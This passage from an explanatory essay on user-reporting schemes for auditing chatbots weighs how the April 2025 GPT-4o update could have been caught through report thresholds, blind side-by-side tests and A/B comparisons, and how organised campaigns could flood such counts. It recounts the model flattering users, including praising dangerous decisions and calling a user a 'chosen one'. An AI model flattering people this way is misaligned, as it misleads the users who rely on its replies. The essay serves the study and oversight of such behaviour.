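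Organized groups could also flood a reporting scheme, as they already do with online reviews. In the earlier example, a group that makes up 20% of users would normally send about 200 of every 1,000 reports. If the alarm goes off when the group's share reaches 35%, a campaign would need to add about 231 false reports to trigger it, since 431/1,231 is 35%. A campaign of that size is plausible, because the #Keep4o posts in one study came from 381 accounts. Sincere users who all report at once would have the same effect on the count.

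A developer can guard against invented reports by checking transcripts against its own records. An outside organization usually can't do this, but it can try to reproduce a sample of the reported replies. Neither check helps with organized campaigns whose reports are genuine. In those cases, it helps to count how many different people report a problem and to examine the replies themselves, using the number of reports only to decide what to investigate first.

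The most serious objection is that a good reporting system could give companies an excuse to test less. Users can report a harm only after it has reached somebody, and in April 2025 OpenAI might not have needed their reports if it had followed up on its own testers' doubts. The scheme can't replace other evaluations, and Dai and colleagues present it as an addition to them, but nothing in its design prevents a company from using it as a substitute.

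Companies may also do nothing with the results. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study but never said whether the study had led it to change its recommendations. Many independent projects, meanwhile, depend on grants and disappear. A sensible compromise would be for the company to collect the reports, since it can check and act on them, and send a copy to an independent body that publishes the totals. The company would then find it harder to hide a pattern in the reports, and the outside body wouldn't have to build its own reporting system.

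### What would these methods have added in April 2025?

A side-by-side test would have supplied the missing controlled comparison between the new GPT-4o and the old one. Volunteers could have sent the same poems, plans and accounts of quarrels to both and judged the replies without knowing which version produced them. If 20% of the old version's replies were flattering and 40% of the new one's were, 100 replies from each would usually be enough to show a difference. But OpenAI would have had to keep the old version available, because a website for auditors can't provide access to it.

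A reporting form would have been most useful before the full release, during the A/B test. OpenAI assigned some users the new model, so it could have compared how many people in each group reported a problem and what they described. If it assigned them at random, both groups would have started out equally inclined to report, so OpenAI would have had much less need to guess at reporting rates. But a flattering model may put people in a better mood and make them less likely to complain. Even so, just a few written accounts of ChatGPT congratulating people on dangerous decisions would have supported the testers' doubts.

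A formal count of reports would probably have saved little time after the release, since OpenAI changed the system prompt within three days. But it might have affected the choice of replacement. The March version had also drawn complaints about flattery, and a threshold set in advance would have applied to it too. OpenAI might still have gone back to that version, but it would have had to decide whether it was good enough, not just better than the April one.

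The people who were happiest with the flattery would still not have reported it. Dai and colleagues suggest accepting reports from users' friends and families, for example from someone whose partner has been called a "chosen one" by a chatbot for two weeks. The Reddit user who worried in April about a friend's relationship advice was making this kind of report. The people running a proper reporting channel could have asked how long it had been going on and whether the friend would share the conversation, then compared the answer with other reports from worried friends. Without the friend's consent, though, OpenAI would have had only a secondhand account, as readers on Reddit did.
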